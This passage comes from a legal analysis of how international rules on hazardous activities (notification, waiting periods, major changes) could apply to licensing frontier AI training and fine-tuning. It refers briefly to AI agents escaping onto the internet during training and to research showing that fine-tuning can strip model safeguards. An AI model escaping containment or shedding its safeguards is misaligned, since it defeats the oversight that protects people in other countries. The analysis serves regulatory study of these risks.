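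The operational part of the guidelines provides for written dissent before a run, rollback plans, and an account of the remaining risks. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist approve the run, according to thezvi. In November, OpenAI added that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review those decisions, overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. All these reviewers belong to OpenAI or its parent foundation, although four outside organizations have since begun assessing its models and safeguards.

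An authority could use much of this in an Article 7 assessment but would need to add to it. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they do not address the theft of weights during pre-training or the risks of internal use. They are also voluntary and do not specifically address harm abroad. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with California and EU law, covers models it has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally.

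The September escape also shows why the authority has to check a safety case for itself. OpenAI's safety case for that run contained a mistaken assumption about internet access, and an official who read it without testing that assumption would have had no reason to object.

thezvi welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He would give the board and the technical staff a veto as well, so that the decision does not rest with one level of management. He also wants OpenAI to treat an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. This would be particularly useful to a regulator, because failed attempts can reveal a dangerous tendency before anyone gets hurt.

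Sean Heelan, a security researcher whom thezvi quotes, wants a stricter standard that would allow a laboratory to run reinforcement learning only if it can guarantee that its agents won't interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses. thezvi would accept some interference if the damage were limited and the company could pay for it. The Prevention Articles do not fully support either position, because due diligence does not require a guarantee and a developer's ability to pay does not release the state from its duty of prevention.

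David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned. In an October 3 essay in The Atlantic, he argued more broadly that relying on trial and error "guarantees periodic failures" and that current tests cannot guarantee safe behavior after deployment, Asianet Newsable reports. He wants laboratories to have as many independent layers of protection as nuclear plants and busy airports. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices, according to The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). If Robinson is right, a state should be reluctant to approve any run whose safety case depends mainly on the model passing tests.

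### The six-month wait

A state of origin that notifies other countries under Article 8 must send them the assessment and the technical information behind it. It then waits up to six months for their replies before it decides on authorization. The International Law Commission considers six months generally enough for them to evaluate the data and reach their own conclusions.

The schedule for the 87-day run in the standing example might look like this if the authority needs 30 days to review the assessment and two weeks to make its final decision.

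| Step | With the full wait | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer applies | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Authority finishes its review | January 31 | January 31 |
| Authority sends the file abroad | February 1 | Not needed |
| Time for replies ends | August 1 | Not needed |
| Authority decides and pre-training begins | August 15 | February 15 |
| Pre-training ends | November 10 | May 13 |

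The wait lasts 181 days. OpenAI's safety pauses were far shorter. In August it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. After the September escape it halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome. But those pauses gave OpenAI's engineers time to fix problems they had already found. A foreign ministry with no AI specialists might need months just to find someone who could understand the file.

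Six months is also a long time in the AI industry. In September 2026, less than a month after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, thezvi judged that Anthropic had a clear edge with Opus 5.5. This one example does not show how often the lead changes, but a developer that planned the world's best model in February could easily be behind by August. The assessment would also become dated, because new models and new methods of attack would have appeared.

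The state has to wait at most six months, and it may decide sooner if every notified country has replied. For a dam on a shared river, it may have to wait for only one neighbor. A stolen model or an escaped agent could do harm almost anywhere, so a state that licenses frontier training might have to notify most of the world's governments and wait for the slowest. It could agree with its main partners on quick replies, but it would still have to wait for the others.

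If the state of origin skips notification, the developer might have to stop in the middle of a training run. Under Article 11, another state with reasonable grounds to expect harm can ask the state of origin to notify it. If the state of origin refuses and the other state is not satisfied with the explanation, the two must consult. During the consultations, the state of origin must suspend the activity for a reasonable period if the other state asks and a suspension is appropriate.

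### Does every hold point restart the clock?

If each hold point required its own notification, the two in the specimen license would add as much as a year to the schedule. No developer could work that way, and states would be tempted to abandon hold points.

The Prevention Articles may not require a state to wait for other countries' comments again before each later stage of training. Article 7 applies to any decision "in respect of the authorization", while Article 8 delays only a "decision on authorization of the activity". If the original file described the later stages, the hold points and the tests that the model had to pass, the notified countries have already had a chance to comment on them. A decision to let the developer continue would then apply the authorization they had seen. This inference rests on a small difference in wording, and a country that objected to the run could reasonably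 dispute it. Its argument would be much stronger if the tests revealed a danger that the original file did not mention.

The notified states should still receive the test results. Article 12 requires states to exchange relevant information while the activity is under way, and the International Law Commission interprets Article 8's duty to send technical information as including data that becomes available later.

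### Notifying early, or for a whole program

A developer can avoid most of the delay by applying early. If the authority notifies other countries of a successor model on August 15, the day pre-training of the first model begins, the six months end on February 15, 2028. Pre-training of the first model will have finished in November, and the developer could spend the next three months on that model's reinforcement learning and testing. Training of the successor could then start with almost no idle time.

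The disadvantage of early notification is that the authority would have to assess the successor before anyone had tested the first model, and those tests would be some of the best evidence about what the successor could do. Early notification saves time because the waiting period runs while information is still scarce, so the file needs a supplement when the test results arrive.

A state that licenses a whole training program could instead send one file for all the runs it expects to permit over the next year. The file would specify the compute limits, the kinds of reinforcement learning allowed, the security standard, and the abilities that would trigger stronger protections. Any run within those limits could start without another wait. If the license lasted 12 months, as in the specimen, the authority could send the file for the next license halfway through the current one, so the developer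 would face the full delay only once, before its first license.

Program-level notification fits Article 7 if the authority has assessed the later runs. That becomes difficult toward the end of the license, when a file sent six months before the start of a 12-month license would be 18 months old and would rely on forecasts for models several steps ahead. A program file is therefore most convincing when the runs are similar in size and method. It would be a poor basis for approving the successor in the earlier example, which uses five times the compute, unless the authority updated the assessment after testing the first model.

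Article 8 does not forbid either approach, as long as the notified countries receive enough information to judge the risk. A file describing only "future AI research" would meet the deadline but give them nothing to evaluate.

### What the file may leave out

A complete file on a frontier training run would be valuable to a thief. It might describe where the developer keeps the weights, how the sandbox works and which attacks have succeeded against it. A state that sent such a file to nearly every government would probably increase the risk it was trying to reduce.

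Article 14 lets the state of origin withhold information that is vital to its national security or to the protection of industrial secrets, or that concerns intellectual property. The state must still cooperate in good faith and provide "as much information as possible under the circumstances". The intellectual property exception could be very broad, because almost everything about a commercial model concerns somebody's intellectual property. The duty of good faith therefore has to prevent the state from using the exception to withhold almost everything.

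In the standing example, the state could reasonably withhold the training code, the dataset's contents, the network's layout and any classified test of the model's ability to help build weapons. It should be able to disclose the planned compute, the kinds of harm that could reach other countries, the estimated likelihood of each, and the license conditions. It could also report that independent testers had attacked the sandbox, and whether they got out, without explaining how. The International Law Commission expects notified states to learn how the activity might harm them, so withholding the conclusions along with the technical details would defeat the purpose of notification.

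The hardest cases concern information that is important but dangerous to share. If testers found that a checkpoint could break into a common type of industrial control system, the countries that use the system would have a strong claim to know. But a detailed account could help their rivals attack those systems. The state of origin could disclose the finding and keep the method secret, or give the details only to the countries that need to repair their systems.

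The evaluation group Apollo Research is examining OpenAI's models under terms that offer a useful precedent for handling such gaps. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its published reports, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them. A state could apply the same rule to the file it sends abroad, so that the government receiving it would at least know which conclusions it was taking on trust.

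## When is a change to a hazardous activity a major change?

The assessment behind a license covers the activity as the operator described it, but operators enlarge their plants and AI developers keep training their models. The state must therefore also require permission for "any major change" in a covered activity (Article 6(1)(b)) and for "any plan to change an activity" that may bring the activity within the articles (Article 6(1)(c)).

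An operator has a strong reason to call a change minor, because a major change requires a new assessment before it can be permitted and may mean another wait of up to six months for other countries to reply.

### What makes a change major

The articles do not define "major". In its commentary, the International Law Commission says that paragraph (b) applies to a major change in a covered activity "where that change may increase the risk" or alter its nature or scope.

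The Commission's clearest examples of a major change are building additional production capacity, using new technology on a large scale, re-routing a highway, and turning an airport runway so that planes take off and land in a different direction. It says more tentatively that changes in investment, in the volume or type of production, in physical structure or in emissions "could also be considered as part of a major change", as could changes that take an activity above an allowed threshold. It cites a 1996 study of environmental assessment by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which probably explains why highways appear in a text about hazardous activities.

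The runway example shows why the Commission did not stop at "increase the risk". Turning a runway may add no flights and make no crash more likely, but it puts different people under the flight path, some of whom may live in another country. A test that counted only the total risk would miss this shift. Julio Barboza raised a similar concern as special rapporteur, warning that a state might carry out a dangerous activity near a border, exposing its neighbor to the risk while sparing itself (International Law Commission, 1993).

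"Alter" also covers both increases and decreases in risk. If a factory replaces a poisonous gas with a less dangerous one that can explode, the total risk may fall, but the authority assessed the risk of poisoning, not explosion. The nature of the risk has changed, so the factory may need new permission.

Small increases in risk are harder to classify. Suppose a licensed depot near a border stores 1,000 tons of a toxic gas, and its owner wants to add 10 tons. A leak could now release slightly more gas, so the change "may increase the risk". If that phrase defines "major", the owner needs new permission to expand by 1 percent. If the phrase is a second condition, the owner needs new permission only if the change is also large.

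The Commission refers to a major change "where that change" may increase the risk, which suggests that a change must both be major and be capable of increasing the risk. The 1994 commentary made this clearer by joining the two requirements with "and". But "major" cannot refer only to physical size, because replacing a good safety valve with a bad one would be a tiny change that added considerable danger. The most sensible reading is that a change is major if its effect on the risk is more than trivial.

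Because of the word "may", the authority still does not have to prove that a change will increase the risk. An operator also can't treat a change as minor just because it doesn't know what the change will do.

### How one test became two

Barboza's 1993 draft required permission "when a major change in the activity is proposed". It applied only to activities that were already covered.

In 1994 the International Law Commission rewrote the sentence on changes to an activity to require permission when "a major change is planned which may transform an activity into" a covered one. The change now had to be major and also bring the activity into scope. Read literally, the new sentence no longer applied to the expansion of a plant that was already dangerous, because the articles already covered that plant. The Commission addressed such plants only in the commentary, which said it was "obvious" that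 major changes to them needed permission too. The Commission's 1996 working group kept the 1994 sentence.

In 1998, the International Law Commission treated the two kinds of change separately. It restored the reference to major changes to covered activities, and in the next sentence required prior authorization whenever "a change is planned which may transform" an activity into a covered one. The commentary doesn't explain why the Commission dropped the word "major" from the second requirement.

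The 2001 text turned the two sentences into paragraphs (b) and (c). The 1998 rule on major changes applied to an activity "so authorized", so a company that had never obtained a license could have argued that it needed no permission to expand. Paragraph (b) closed this small gap by covering any activity within the articles' scope, licensed or not.

A small change can be enough under (c), because the Commission kept "major" in (b) and removed it from (c). There is a good reason for this difference, though the Commission did not give it. An authority has already examined a licensed activity and can tolerate some variation in it, but an activity outside the articles may never have been examined, and the change may be an authority's only chance to examine it before the danger arises.

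Suppose storing more than 200 tons of a gas creates a risk of significant harm abroad. An owner who adds 10 tons to a 195-ton depot needs permission under Article 6(1)(c), but one who adds 10 tons to a 1,000-ton depot probably does not need it under Article 6(1)(b). Under the 1994 text, the owner of the smaller depot could have argued that an expansion of about 5 percent was not major.

Paragraph (c) applies only to a "plan", so it does not cover the reservoir that an earthquake makes dangerous, which needs permission under (a) instead. Paragraph (c) is also hard to enforce, because the operator of a harmless activity has no license and may never have spoken to a regulator. The operator may cross the threshold without noticing unless the state publishes a recognizable one, such as the 200 tons in this example.

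Gradual growth is a problem under (b) that the articles do not address. An owner licensed at 210 tons who adds 10 tons a year would double the depot in 21 years without making a change that looked major. The state can prevent this by comparing the depot's size after each change with the size it last approved, rather than with the previous year's size.

### Longer lives for old reactors

The Espoo Convention, the 1991 treaty on cross-border environmental assessment that the Commission cites under Article 7, also applies to "any major change to an activity". Under the convention, such a change leads to notification and an assessment, but the country of origin still makes the final decision.

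The convention does not define "major" either. UNECE's *Guidance on the Practical Application of the Espoo Convention* (2006) suggests that neighboring countries agree on thresholds. It also advises a country to notify its neighbors even if harm to them seems unlikely, so that it does not have to explain itself after the assessment is over. If two countries disagree about whether a project is likely to cause significant harm across the border, either may ask an inquiry commission for advice. The country of origin therefore first decides whether the convention applies, but a neighbor can challenge that decision.

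Nuclear power has been the hardest test of the convention's wording. According to Ecoclub Rivne's *Operation of old nuclear units according to the new rules*, Ukraine extended the operating lives of two old reactors at Rivne, and an environmental group complained in 2011. The Ecologist's *Europe's ageing nuclear reactors will have to undergo environmental assessments* reports that the convention's compliance committee concluded that a lifetime extension was a major change "even in the absence of any works".

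In the committee's view, letting an activity go on for longer than planned can be a major change by itself. Extending a reactor's operation does not immediately change the reactor, but it adds years of operation, more spent fuel and more wear on irreplaceable parts.

That view had large consequences. Mraz (2022), in *Nuclear Power Plants Lifetime Extension*, counted about 120 European reactors more than 30 years old and reported that complaints under the convention covered 55 reactors at 16 sites in 2020. According to the Ecologic Institute, which advised the German government, the parties set up a working group led by Britain and Germany in 2017 to draft guidance on lifetime extensions. They adopted the guidance at a meeting in December 2020. The Council of the EU called the issue the most sensitive item on the meeting's agenda.

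The Espoo guidance uses a combination of physical and legal conditions to identify a lifetime extension (Joint Project, *Non Paper Espoo Guidance*, 2023). It lists typical situations, the first of which is the expiry of a time-limited license (Giersch, *Life Time Extension of Nuclear Power Plants*, 2022). The guidance is not binding, but governments have used it. In January 2021, Italy's environment ministry cited it in a letter to France about a draft decision by the French nuclear regulator (Italy's Practice, *The Lifetime Extension of French Nuclear Power Plants*, 2022).

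When a license expires, the operator needs a new authorization under Article 6(a), and nobody has to decide whether the extension is a major change. That question arises under (b) only if the license has no end date. One comment in the 1993 debate was that the draft had no rule on periodic renewal, and the final articles have none either.

### The Doel judgment

The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed the same problem under EU law. The EU's directive on environmental impact assessment has its own rules for projects that affect another member state, as the European Commission's *Guidance on the Application of the Environmental Impact Assessment Procedure* explains.

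In 2003 Belgium decided to close its nuclear reactors after 40 years of operation. In 2015 its parliament passed a law letting the two oldest reactors at Doel, near the Dutch border, run for another ten years, and the operator agreed to spend about €700 million on modernizing them. Nobody carried out an environmental assessment before parliament passed the law. Two environmental groups challenged the law, and Belgium's Constitutional Court asked the EU Court for guidance.

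In its judgment of July 29, 2019 (case C-411/17), the EU Court treated the law extending the Doel reactors' operation by ten years and the modernization work as a single project because they were so closely linked. It found that the extension and major renovation together created environmental risks on a scale comparable to those when the reactors first went into service. Belgium therefore had to complete an assessment before passing the law, and the assessment had to include the Netherlands because Doel is so close to the border.

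The works mattered more in the Doel case than in the Rivne case. The EU Court relied on the combination of extra operating time and renovation, and it had held in earlier judgments that renewing a permit without works that alter the site is not a "project". An extension without works might therefore be a major change under the Espoo Convention but not require an assessment under the EU directive.

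The directive also has a less demanding test than comparing a change with a new start. For some industries, it sets a size at which a new project always needs an assessment, and an extension that reaches that size by itself needs one too. For example, a power station that burns fuel needs an assessment if its heat output is at least 300 megawatts, so a 300-megawatt extension also needs one. National authorities must screen smaller changes that may have significant adverse effects. Nuclear power stations have no size threshold, so the EU Court had to compare the risks of the change with those of a new start.

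The Belgian court annulled the law in March 2020 but kept it in effect until the end of 2022 at the latest, to protect the electricity supply. Belgium began the cross-border assessment in 2021, according to Mraz. By then the reactors had been running under the extension for several years, so the assessment could no longer come before the change.

### The American rule for changes at nuclear plants

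An American nuclear plant makes too many changes for regulators to approve each one. Under the federal regulation 10 CFR 50.59, the company that holds the license decides whether it can make a change without approval or must first ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to amend the license.

Before 1999, the company had to ask whether the probability or consequences of an accident "may be increased". This test is almost the same as the International Law Commission's "may increase the risk", and it caused the same difficulty as in the gas depot example because, read literally, it required approval for any increase, however small. The NRC replaced it with a rule that allows increases without approval if they are not "more than minimal".

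The company now compares the change with the plant's safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the accidents its designers considered. It needs an amendment if the change would do any of the following:

- increase the likelihood or consequences of an accident or equipment failure in the report by more than a minimal amount
- make possible a type of accident, or a result of an equipment failure, that the report does not cover
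- exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that hold in radioactive material
- depart from the report's methods of calculation

A change to the technical specifications that form part of the license always needs an amendment.

Industry guidance that the NRC has endorsed defines a "minimal" increase in radiation dose as no more than 10 percent of the difference between the dose currently calculated for an accident and the legal limit. If the calculated dose is 5 rem (a unit of radiation dose) and the limit is 25 rem, the difference is 20 rem, so an increase of up to 2 rem is minimal.

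The next change starts from 7 rem, so it may add at most 1.8 rem. After n changes of the maximum size, 0.9ⁿ of the original gap remains, so seven changes could use up more than half of it. To limit this, the guidance also requires the new dose to stay within the figure that NRC staff use when they review that type of accident. That figure is often well below the legal limit.

For each change it evaluates, the company must write down why no amendment was necessary. It sends the NRC a summary at least every two years and keeps the records of changes to the plant until the license ends. NRC inspectors check a sample, usually after the company has made its decision.

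The San Onofre nuclear plant in California shows what can go wrong. In 2010 and 2011, Southern California Edison replaced the plant's steam generators, which are huge components containing thousands of thin tubes. The new ones had more tubes, a different alloy and a different internal design. Edison obtained license amendments for some related technical specifications, but concluded under 50.59 that the new design itself did not need one.

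In January 2012, a steam generator tube at Southern California Edison's San Onofre nuclear plant began to leak after less than a year of use. Investigators found that tubes had vibrated and rubbed against each other because the computer model used in the design had badly underestimated the flow of steam. In May 2013, an NRC licensing board ruled that the plan to restart one reactor amounted to a change in its license and required a chance for a public hearing. Edison closed the plant the following month, and the NRC later vacated the ruling because there was nothing left to decide. In 2014, the NRC's inspector general found that inspectors had missed an opportunity to question Edison's analysis.

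An amendment application might not have exposed the error, since NRC reviewers could have accepted the same model, but it would have put the design before people who did not work for Edison or its supplier. Under 50.59, the company's prediction of a change's effects determines whether anyone outside the company checks that prediction in advance.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

American medical device makers also make the first decision about whether a change needs new approval. Most devices that require clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) need it again if a change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". This is awkward for manufacturers of devices that use AI, who may want to retrain the software whenever they have new data, because each new version could require another application.

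In 2022 Congress gave the FDA express authority to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again. Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, a plan has three parts. It describes each intended change. It sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the update, and what results a new version must achieve. And it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

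A 2019 FDA discussion paper describes hypothetical hospital software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The manufacturer has agreed with the FDA that it may retrain the software to give fewer false alarms, as long as it detects real emergencies as well as before. The retrained version meets that standard, and the manufacturer finds that it can also predict instability 15 minutes in advance. The manufacturer may release the version with fewer false alarms, but it must apply again before offering the prediction, because doctors would be using the software for something the FDA had not reviewed.

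The FDA applied this idea in February 2020, when it authorized Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart, along with a plan for future modifications.

The manufacturer records its tests and updates in its quality system, where FDA inspectors can examine them. If a new version fails the agreed tests, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. The FDA must also find the original device safe and effective without the planned changes, so a manufacturer can't use a promised improvement to get a poor device approved.

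### How the tests compare with Article 6

| Rule | Who decides whether a change needs new approval or assessment | What they measure | What record they keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 6(1)(b) | The state of origin | Whether the change is major and may increase the risk or alter its nature or scope | The articles do not specify one |
| Article 6(1)(c) | The state of origin | Whether the change may bring the activity within the articles | The articles do not specify one |
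| Espoo Convention | The country of origin, which a neighbor may challenge | Whether the change is major and likely to cause significant harm across the border | Notification, assessment and final decision, all sent to the neighbor |
| EU directive | National authorities, subject to the courts | Size thresholds, comparison with a new project, or likely significant effects | A public assessment, or published reasons for not requiring one |
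| 10 CFR 50.59 | The license holder, subject to inspection | Whether the change has more than a minimal effect on the accidents in the safety report, or creates a new type | A written evaluation, with a summary to the NRC at least every two years |
| Predetermined change control plan | The FDA in advance, then the manufacturer within the plan | Whether the change is in the plan and passes its tests | The approved plan and the manufacturer's test results |

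Article 6 requires the state to demand prior authorization, but it doesn't forbid letting operators decide which changes are minor. A state could adopt a version of 10 CFR 50.59 if it published the criteria and inspected the records. "More than minimal" is a lower threshold than "major", so operators would ask for approval more often than Article 6(1)(b) requires. After San Onofre, a careful state might also want notice of large design changes before they take effect, even if the operator thinks they are safe.

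A state that adapted 10 CFR 50.59 would have to add a criterion for harm abroad. The existing criterion on new types of accident roughly matches a change in the nature of the risk, but no criterion covers a change that moves an existing risk toward another country. Operators would have to assess, for example, whether the change could expose people whom the original assessment did not consider. The state could not use a version of 50.59 for Article 6(1)(c), because an activity outside the articles may have no license or safety report to compare the change with.

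A predetermined plan fits Article 6 more easily because the authority gives permission before the operator makes the changes. The authority can also base its decision on an assessment of the whole range of planned changes, as Article 7 requires. The plan has to be specific enough to allow a meaningful assessment. Permission for "future improvements" would let the operator decide which changes were authorized.

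## Is fine-tuning or scaling up a model a major change?

A developer may modify a frontier model every few weeks, and each time somebody has to decide whether the change needs new permission. Article 6(1)(b) requires permission for a major change to a covered activity, and Article 6(1)(c) requires it for any planned change that may bring an activity within the articles. Neither test refers to computing power, although most existing AI rules depend on it.

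Most of the cases below concern the developer in the standing example, which pre-trained its model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The license for its training program is like the specimen above and covers that run and the post-training in the schedule. A step that the authority has already assessed and permitted is not a change, so the tests matter only for steps the license does not cover.

### A larger successor

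The developer wants to train a successor with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, five times the compute of its predecessor. Under a program license, this is a major change and Article 6(1)(b) applies. It closely resembles the International Law Commission's first example of a major change, building additional production capacity, and it exceeds the license's compute ceiling. If the state licenses each run separately, the successor is a new activity and needs permission under Article 6(1)(a) instead.

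A successor of the same size is harder to classify. If the developer trains a second model with the same number of parameters, on newer data of the same kind, in the same cluster, the authority could reasonably decide that this is not a major change. But suppose the developer has also found a training method that reaches a given level of performance with a third of the compute. A new run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would then perform as well as a run of 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP using the old method. The International Law Commission counts the large-scale use of new technology in an existing activity as a major change, so Article 6(1)(b) can apply even if the compute stays the same.

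Developers can also scale up their models in small steps. If each new model used 20 percent more training compute than the last, the ninth increase would bring compute to more than five times the original amount. As with the gas depot, the authority should compare each training run with the largest one it has assessed rather than with the previous one.

### A long reinforcement learning run

Next, suppose the developer keeps its existing model and gives it a reinforcement learning run that uses as much compute as pre-training. That adds 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and brings the total to 1.2 × 10²⁶. The run would take at least another 87 days on the same chips, and probably longer, because reinforcement learning tends to use chips less efficiently than pre-training does.

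Article 6(1)(b) applies here too. The run exceeds the license's ceiling of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the stronger reason is that it may change the nature of the risk. It could turn a model that predicts text into an agent like the ones that reached the internet during OpenAI's training in 2026.

A much shorter run can also make a large difference. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek reported applying reinforcement learning to a pre-trained model without first showing it worked examples. The model's success rate on a mathematics competition for American high school students rose from about 16 percent to more than 70 percent. The reinforcement learning took roughly 100,000 chip-hours, less than 4 percent of the about 2.8 million used to train the original model. The same share of the standing example's pre-training would take the developer's cluster about three days.

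*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) disputes that such gains show new reasoning ability. Given enough attempts at each problem, the original models solved at least as many problems as the versions trained with reinforcement learning. The paper concludes that the training mostly made models better at finding answers they could already produce.

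That distinction has limited importance for a regulator, because a model that breaks into a server once in 200 attempts is much less useful to a criminal than one that succeeds half the time, even if the second has learned nothing new. But if Yue and colleagues are right, officials could get some warning by testing the pre-trained model many times before reinforcement learning begins. If the model succeeds once in 200 attempts on average, they would need about 600 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing a success. Such testing would not detect an ability that reinforcement learning created, and Yue and colleagues' experiments used much shorter training than the run imagined here.

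Reinforcement learning can also change how a model behaves, as it apparently did with OpenAI's cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. The authority should therefore consider what the training rewards as well as how much compute it uses. A three-day run that rewards the model for exploiting software flaws may be a major change, even if a three-day extension of training the authority has already examined may not be.

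If the model was too weak to be covered before the change, Article 6(1)(c) applies instead. For example, a developer planning to train a small coding model to attack networks would need permission if the result might pose a risk of significant harm abroad, even if the training was too short to count as a major change.

### Two small fine-tunes

An insurer asks the developer for a version of the model that can handle shipping claims. The developer fine-tunes the model on one billion tokens of policies and claims:

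C = 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10⁹ = 3 × 10²¹ FLOP

This is one part in 20,000 of the pre-training compute. The developer's cluster could finish in just over six minutes, for about $4,200 assuming $2 per chip-hour.

Neither test would normally apply. Knowing more about marine insurance doesn't help anyone cause significant harm abroad, and the developer is using the same cluster with the same security. The training takes six minutes, so it would make little sense to wait up to six months for other countries' views on it.

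If the developer spends the same amount on a version that no longer refuses dangerous requests, or that has detailed knowledge of how to make a weapon, Article 6(1)(b) applies because the change may considerably increase the risk. If the original model was harmless enough to fall outside the articles, Article 6(1)(c) applies instead.

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, describe two ways a modification can make a model more dangerous. It can improve the model's capabilities, or it can compromise the safety features that the original developer added. Either can happen by accident. The paper cites 2023 research showing that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even if the user doesn't intend it to, so the insurance version might be less safe than expected.

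Later studies suggest that very little training may be enough:

- Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions that had nothing to do with programming.
- Russinovich and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, reported in February 2026 that training on a single prompt could weaken safeguards, including against unrelated kinds of request. They tested 15 models with published weights.
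- Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, fine-tuned a model on 1,000 worked solutions in under half an hour on 16 chips. The number of competition mathematics problems it solved rose from 8 to 15 out of 30.

These results don't show that every small fine-tune is dangerous. Betley and colleagues chose questions likely to reveal the problem, and the Microsoft team was trying to remove the safeguards. The mathematics test had only 30 questions, and the worked solutions came from a stronger model, so the fine-tune passed on an ability that model already had.

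Evidence also suggests that the original model limits what fine-tuning can add. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to train the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and computer hacking. According to its *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the fine-tuned model still performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of danger in both fields. This is reassuring about gpt-oss, but a stronger original model would raise the limit.

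A developer needs permission before making a major change, but may not know whether a fine-tune is harmful until it has tested the result. For small fine-tunes, the developer can usually solve this by training a copy in a secure cluster with no tools or outside connection. Six minutes of such training creates hardly any risk to other countries. The risk arises when people start using the copy, so the developer can test it first and apply for permission if the tests reveal a problem.

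Whether a modification is a major change also depends on the developer's purpose and precautions. Companies make versions with fewer safeguards to find out what their models can do, as OpenAI did before the July intrusion. Such a version could be a minor change if it stays in a well-tested sandbox and a major one if it can reach other computers. Filters on the developer's servers may also stop some requests that the modified model would no longer refuse.

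### New tools and more computing power

A developer can make a finished model more powerful without further training by giving it a web browser, letting it run programs, connecting it to other copies of itself, or allowing it more time to work on each problem. Engineers call the software that does this "scaffolding", and Williams and colleagues treat it as a form of modification alongside fine-tuning.

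In Muennighoff and colleagues' experiment, letting the fine-tuned model work longer raised its score from 15 problems to 17. This gain is weak evidence by itself. The agents' heavy use of computation in the July intrusion is a more serious example.

A threshold based on training compute counts none of this. The model in the standing example uses about 10¹² operations to produce a token, so an answer that takes a million tokens of reasoning uses about 10¹⁸ FLOP. The compute used for the insurance fine-tune could produce 3,000 such answers.

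Article 6(1)(b) can apply if operating the model is part of the covered activity. In the International Law Commission's view, risk depends on how an activity is carried out, and its runway example involves a change in how an airport operates. Giving internal agents access to the live internet is therefore likely to be a major change if the authority assessed them without it. So is letting them work unsupervised for days if the assessment assumed hourly human checks.

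Adding a calculator or a spelling checker would be neither a major change nor one that brings the activity within the scope of the articles. Serving more customers with the same product would usually be minor too, although the International Law Commission mentions that production volume could be part of a major change. A tenfold increase in users might matter if the original assessment relied on staff reviewing suspicious conversations by hand.

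Article 6(1)(c) covers models that are harmless only because they can't do much outside the conversation. For example, a company might use a modest model to answer questions about laboratory procedures and then plan to connect it to equipment that makes DNA. The International Law Commission says paragraph (c) covers a change "in the conduct of an activity that is otherwise innocuous", which fits this case well even though the model stays the same.

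A license that covers only the training run leaves these changes to be authorized some other way. The specimen license covers internal use through its second hold point, but a state would need to specify that the authority's consent applies only to the tools and conditions the authority had examined.

### Published weights in another country

Suppose an American developer publishes the weights of the model in the standing example, and a company in Chile downloads and fine-tunes them on its own computers. Chile is the state of origin for the fine-tuning because the company does it there. The United States does not become responsible for authorizing the work merely because an American company made the original model.

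The word "control" in the definition of a state of origin would not make the United States one either. The International Law Commission uses it for a state that exercises authority in fact without having it in law, such as an occupying power. Neither an American company that published its weights nor the American government has authority over what happens in Chile.

Which part of Article 6 applies depends on what the Chilean company was doing before:

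- If it already used the model for something harmless and the new training may make the model dangerous, it needs permission under Article 6(1)(c).
- If it downloaded the weights in order to make a dangerous version, there is no earlier activity to change, and it needs permission under Article 6(1)(a).
- If it was already carrying out a covered activity with the model, a fine-tune that may add significantly to the risk is a major change under Article 6(1)(b).
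- If it wants a version for shipping claims and the safeguards survive, neither test for changes applies.

If the company plans the work in Chile but rents chips in Norway, both countries could qualify as the state of origin, which is the one where the activity is "planned or carried out". Norway has the stronger link because the computation takes place there, but Chile can regulate the company and question its staff, so both may have to comply.

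If the company instead fine-tunes the model through the American developer's online service, the weights stay on the developer's servers. If those servers are in the United States, the training takes place there and the United States is again a state of origin. The developer can also inspect the training data and refuse the job, which it could not do after publishing the weights.

The United States still has a duty concerning its own developer. Publishing weights is a major change to a licensed training program even if nobody trains the model further, because the developer loses its server filters and can't recall the copies. The assessment has to consider what other people are likely to do with the weights. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) described the common guardrails on AI systems as easy and inexpensive to remove through fine-tuning, so an American authority could not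 plausibly call their removal unforeseeable now.

The duty of notification may also require a state to notify the country where the original model was developed. If Chile's assessment found that the modified American model could cause significant harm in the United States, Chile would have to notify the American government.

In practice, Chile may never learn of the one-billion-token fine-tune. Sixteen chips of the kind in the standing example could finish it in about five and a half days, and detecting such a small run is a separate problem.

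### How the European Union treats modified models

The European Union uses different tests for the original developer and for others who modify a model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat another party as the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For the running example, that threshold is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, equivalent to fine-tuning on about 6.7 trillion tokens.

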